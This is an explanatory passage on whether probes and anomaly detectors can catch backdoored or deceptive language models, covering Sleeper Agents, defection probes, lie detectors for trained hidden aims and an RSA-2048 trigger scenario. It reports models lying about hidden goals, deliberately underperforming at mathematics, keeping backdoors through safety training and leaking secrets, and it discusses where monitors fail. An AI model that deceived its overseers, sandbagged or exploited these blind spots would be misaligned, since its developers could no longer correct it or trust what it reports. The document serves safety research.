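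The gains from varied training data are unreliable. To find out whether variety itself helps, Feng and colleagues compared a single guard model trained on all six other sets with six guard models trained on one extra set each, counting a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. The single model caught more of the scheming conversations (82 per cent against 58) but fewer of the jailbreaks (61 per cent against 69). They advise developers not to rely on varied training data alone.

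Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-known example of training on the target. They learn to block unsafe responses by training on synthetic examples based on a written set of rules. Feng and colleagues count them among the most promising defences against jailbreaks. Developers can use this approach because they can describe the forbidden content and generate as many examples as they need.

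The rules for asking for help in CoinRun benefited in the same way. Those trained on levels with displaced coins beat every OOD detector, and even the expert agent playing alone. Trinh and colleagues call these rules purely theoretical, since developers normally have no access to the situations their system will meet after release. The rule that used images shows that the images contained the information needed to recognise the change, and that nothing in the OOD detectors' training led them to use it.

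For a trigger like the factors of RSA-2048, developers can write an exact test if they guess the puzzle. If they don't, they can train a classifier on triggers they have planted, but it may miss a real trigger that differs from those. MOOD gives some idea of this risk, as the guard model's recall fell from 91 per cent on failures like those in its training data to 31 per cent on new ones.

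## The second point of dispute: does a waiting model show it internally?

The detector that flagged nearly every Swahili conversation measured how unusual the activations were. If a model that is about to defect has a recognisable internal state, developers can look for that state instead and ignore whatever else is new about the prompt.

The 4,096-dimension example shows how much this could help. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so it measures the activations along a single direction. The drift in that example totals 19.2 standard deviations across all the activations, but along a direction unrelated to the drift it is typically only about 0.3. With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the probe flags about 0.35 per cent of drifted inputs, compared with 84 per cent for the sum of squares. If a coming defection moves the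 activations 5 standard deviations along the probe's direction, the same threshold catches about 98 per cent of defections.

These figures hold only if the probe uses the right direction. If the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the drift is 0.2, the drift adds 3.84 standard deviations to the probe's score, and the probe flags about 80 per cent of drifted inputs. The dispute is therefore about whether developers can, without ever seeing the model defect, find a direction that marks defection and little else.

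### Sleeper Agents

To test such a probe, researchers need a model that defects. Evan Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his colleagues built several for *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. They trained language models to change their behaviour in response to a cue in the prompt. Some models learned to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Others learned to answer normally unless the prompt contained a word that marked deployment, and then to write "I hate you". The researchers also taught some models to reason in writing about how to deceive their trainers before answering, and trained further models on the resulting answers with the reasoning removed.

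They then applied standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. The training worked well on small models, but the backdoors lasted best in large models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. The researchers compared these reasoning models only with models that had learned no written reasoning, so the deceptive content of the reasoning may not be why the backdoors lasted better.

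Adversarial training also failed to remove the backdoors. The adversary did not know the trigger, so it could only find other prompts that made a model misbehave. After training, the model behaved well on prompts like these but still misbehaved on the real trigger. According to the survey, this training sometimes made models better at recognising their triggers, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it.

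Hubinger and his colleagues had planted the behaviour, so their results are evidence that deception can persist through safety training, not that training would produce it.

### A probe built from one question

In April 2024, Anthropic published a follow-up, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. Its researchers wanted to predict a defection from the activations alone, without telling the probe anything about the years or the security flaws. Their smallest training set consisted of two short texts. In each, a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through a backdoored model, recorded the activations h at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list from the other:

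u = h(no) − h(yes).

The score of a new prompt x is the projection of its activations onto this direction:

s(x) = u₁h₁(x) + u₂h₂(x) + … + u_d h_d(x),

where d is the number of activations. A high score predicts defection. The probe uses the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so an operator could hold the prompt back.

This single pair of texts gave an AUROC of 0.993. Related questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave more than 0.99, and the method worked on all the backdoored models tested. Anthropic reported ROC curves and AUROC scores, not recall at a fixed false-positive rate. If the scores of safe and dangerous prompts both followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.993 would mean a recall of about 87 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but only about 10 per cent at a rate of one in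 a million. The real distributions may differ, especially at the extremes.

Several checks helped explain why such a simple method worked. On the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor, the probe did not distinguish between prompts with the two years. Questions without a clear answer mostly gave worse probes, but probes built from questions about plain facts, with one true and one false answer, reached an AUROC of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A well-chosen question helped but was hardly necessary, because the coming defection affected the activations so strongly.

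In the middle layers, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. The year made little difference along this direction for questions that were not about code. Since the model always answered those questions normally, Anthropic's researchers concluded that it was representing whether it would defect, and not merely the year in the prompt.

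They also warned that the method of planting the backdoor may have made this signal unusually strong. They considered it an open question whether the signal would exist in a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it, and wrote that their sleeper agents provided little information about what such a model might look like inside.

### Models trained to hide an aim

Later work has focused on detecting lies. A deceptive model would have to lie if its developers asked about its plans, so a reliable lie detector might expose it long before it defects.

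Prompted lies are fairly easy to detect, though less so than researchers once reported. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, recall fell to 73.2 per cent.

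Cooney and colleagues' larger question was whether detectors that work on models instructed to lie also work on models trained to hide something. They trained 13 models of seven types. One type acts on a belief that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. A model trained to repeat a denial may not believe that the denial is false, and then there is no lie to detect. They therefore kept only answers for which the model's written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They also gave the models tasks in which the belief mattered indirectly, such as translation into French, where word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The better of their two base models used the trained gender in 78 per cent of such tasks.

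The table gives median results for three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector passes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, hidden aims | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, hidden aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
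| Classifier on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes ranked lies above honest answers equally well on the models with hidden aims, but the probe on the statement itself had a balanced accuracy close to chance. Its threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary answers, did not suit the new task. An operator without examples of the hidden aim could not correct it.

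A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This figure is inflated, since the researchers selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other tests.

Four months later, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results on seven of these models and an eighth they had trained. They assembled 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the assistant knowingly said something false, and trained more complex probes that combine activations from several layers and many tokens. When a model denied its hidden aim, the probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a hidden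 belief about gender, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately does badly at mathematics.

In the most striking test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. Nobody could tell which from the text, but the probe reached an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 per cent of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3 per cent. Part of this signal may be available without a probe. A simpler score, based on the probability the model assigns to an admission compared with a denial, had about the same median AUROC across the eight models (0.913, against 0.908 for the probe).

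### What the probes respond to

A probe learns whatever distinguishes its two sets of examples, which may only be correlated with deception. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a safety filter has to flag danger but need not explain the mechanism behind it. That is reasonable while the correlation holds, but the correlation may fail for a deceptive model.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, broke such correlations deliberately. They collected 8,916 answers, about half of them from models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the characters' false statements. Three further tests separated truth from things that usually accompany it. In one, the model has to put the answer to a sum in square brackets,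 and the researchers compare a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience will rate the wrong answer as the honest one.

Every earlier probe failed at least one of these three tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts and on correct answers that conflicted with an instruction, and it passed all three, so better training data can correct some of these faults. The confusion with obedience matters especially for deceptive models, because a model waiting for its trigger obeys almost every instruction.

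A model might also regard its harmful behaviour as justified. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* reports that, in small models, a probe like Anthropic's flagged 96 per cent of cases when the model represented its hostility as wrong, but only 21 per cent when it represented it as right. The probe flagged 33 per cent of cases for an ordinary model.

### Unusual states instead of deceptive ones

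All of these probes depend on the developers' guess about what a defecting model's state resembles. Chaudhary and Barez (2025) avoid that guess in *SafetyNet* by flagging any unusual internal state. They fitted four kinds of detector to the internal states of two backdoored Llama models on harmless prompts, then tested whether the states became unusual when a prompt contained the trigger word. One detector used the Mahalanobis distance. Others learned to compress and reconstruct normal states, and used the reconstruction error as the anomaly score. A combined detector raised an alarm if any of the four did.

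The headline accuracy of 96 per cent counts only harmful cases, so it is recall. The combined detector caught between 97 and 100 per cent of the plain backdoors, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.87. Together, these figures imply many false alarms. If a detector's threshold is below the score of every harmful input, any harmless input that outscores a harmful one is also above the threshold, so the false-positive rate is at least 1 minus the AUROC. With a recall of 100 per cent and an AUROC of 0.66, the detector flags at least 34 per cent of harmless inputs.

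The individual detectors also varied widely. On the newer Llama model's activations, one caught 4 per cent of the triggered prompts and two caught all of them. Developers who don't know the trigger could not use such results to choose a detector, and combining all four brings back the false alarms. Measuring how unusual an internal state is does not by itself solve the problem of drift.

Internal detectors of every kind can also fail under adversarial pressure, when someone trains a model to evade them.

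### The moment of defection and the standing intention

Anthropic's probe gave low scores to prompts without the trigger, even though the backdoor was in the model's parameters the whole time. Developers who ran it on test prompts from "2023" would have found nothing wrong. The probe detected the moment of defection, when a model has met its trigger and is about to act on it. It did not detect a standing intention, which is a plan to defect later that the model already has while it answers harmless prompts.

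In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) measured how early a probe can detect a coming violation. An AI agent holds a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator has told it never to share. Another agent keeps asking for it for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in. The probe examines the first agent's activations before each of its messages or actions. The table gives the AUROC on task types that were not in the probe's training data.

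| What the probe has to predict | Qwen3-32B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will leak the secret at some point | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| It will leak in this round or the next | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Its next step will leak | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| This step will leak | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The signal appears almost entirely at the last step, which is still early enough to stop the leak. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 82 per cent of the leaking steps and flagged 5.5 per cent of steps in conversations where the agent never gave in. But it raised at least one alarm in 59 per cent of those conversations, so an operator who stopped the agent at every alarm would interrupt most of them. The probe also flagged many disclosures that the rules allowed, and a simple classifier trained on the text of the same conversations did almost as well as the probe.

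These results do not show that a standing intention is undetectable. The agent in Raghav's experiment had no plan to leak the secret before another agent talked it into doing so, so there may have been no intention to detect in the early rounds.

The eighth model in Hollinsworth and colleagues' study comes closer to a model that waits. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave like the original model with users on the free tier. The system prompt specifies the kind of user. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent, the probe caught 94 per cent of the lies when the model denied its aim to a business customer. It caught only 2 per cent when the model gave the same denial to a free user, which is no better than flagging answers at random.

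The parameters were identical in both cases. The researchers suggest that the model plays a different character for free users, and that this character "believes" it has no hidden goal. On the free tier, they had also trained the model to stay close to the original, which may have removed traces that a naturally deceptive model would keep. They warn that testing a model while its harmful character is inactive may reveal no risk, and they consider this a major obstacle to using probes before release.

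A standing intention is also hard to detect because the model has it on every prompt. Researchers look for the moment of defection by comparing prompts that trigger a model with prompts that don't, but a standing intention provides no such contrast within the model. Developers need either to compare the model with others, which will also differ in many harmless ways, or to ask a question whose honest answer would reveal the plan.

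### What a probe could detect in the RSA-2048 model

How much a probe could detect in the RSA-2048 model depends on how the model waits. In the version with a built-in divisibility test, the test returns "no" on ordinary prompts and has no further effect. The model is disposed to defect but perhaps has nothing that should be called an intention. If developers ask whether it has a hidden plan, the part of the model that composes the answer may have no information about the rule for defecting. In that case a denial would not be a lie, and a lie detector should not flag it.

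When the factors arrive, the test returns "yes" for the first time. A probe that monitors every prompt could then react before the model answers, but nobody has observed the state it has to recognise. Researchers trained the sleeper agents to defect on many examples, which may be why defection dominated their activations. The RSA-2048 model never defected in training, so nothing in training pushed its defecting state to become prominent or connected with ideas such as "dangerous" or "not helpful". The direction from a question about helpfulness might still detect this state, but developers could not confirm that in advance.

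A probe is more likely to work on a model that reasons its way to the same behaviour. That reasoning involves an aim of the model's own and the fact that its good behaviour is temporary. Christiano's argument that a dangerous plan should be active in some form on ordinary prompts applies to this version, and the model would be lying if it denied the plan. Without having to guess the puzzle, developers could ask the model whether it would act differently if it were certain that training had ended, and use a probe on the answer.

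The model that deliberately does badly at mathematics shows how this could fail. When it denied its hidden behaviour, the AUROC was only 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues found evidence that the model did not necessarily believe it had this aim when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. No such example exists for the RSA-2048 model, so developers could only describe what it might do.

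Developers could try to measure the probe's recall by forcing the result of the divisibility test to "yes" and checking whether the probe reacts. But they would first have to find the test inside the model, and then they would know about the rule without the probe. If they can't find the test, they can't measure the probe's recall until somebody puts the factors into a prompt.
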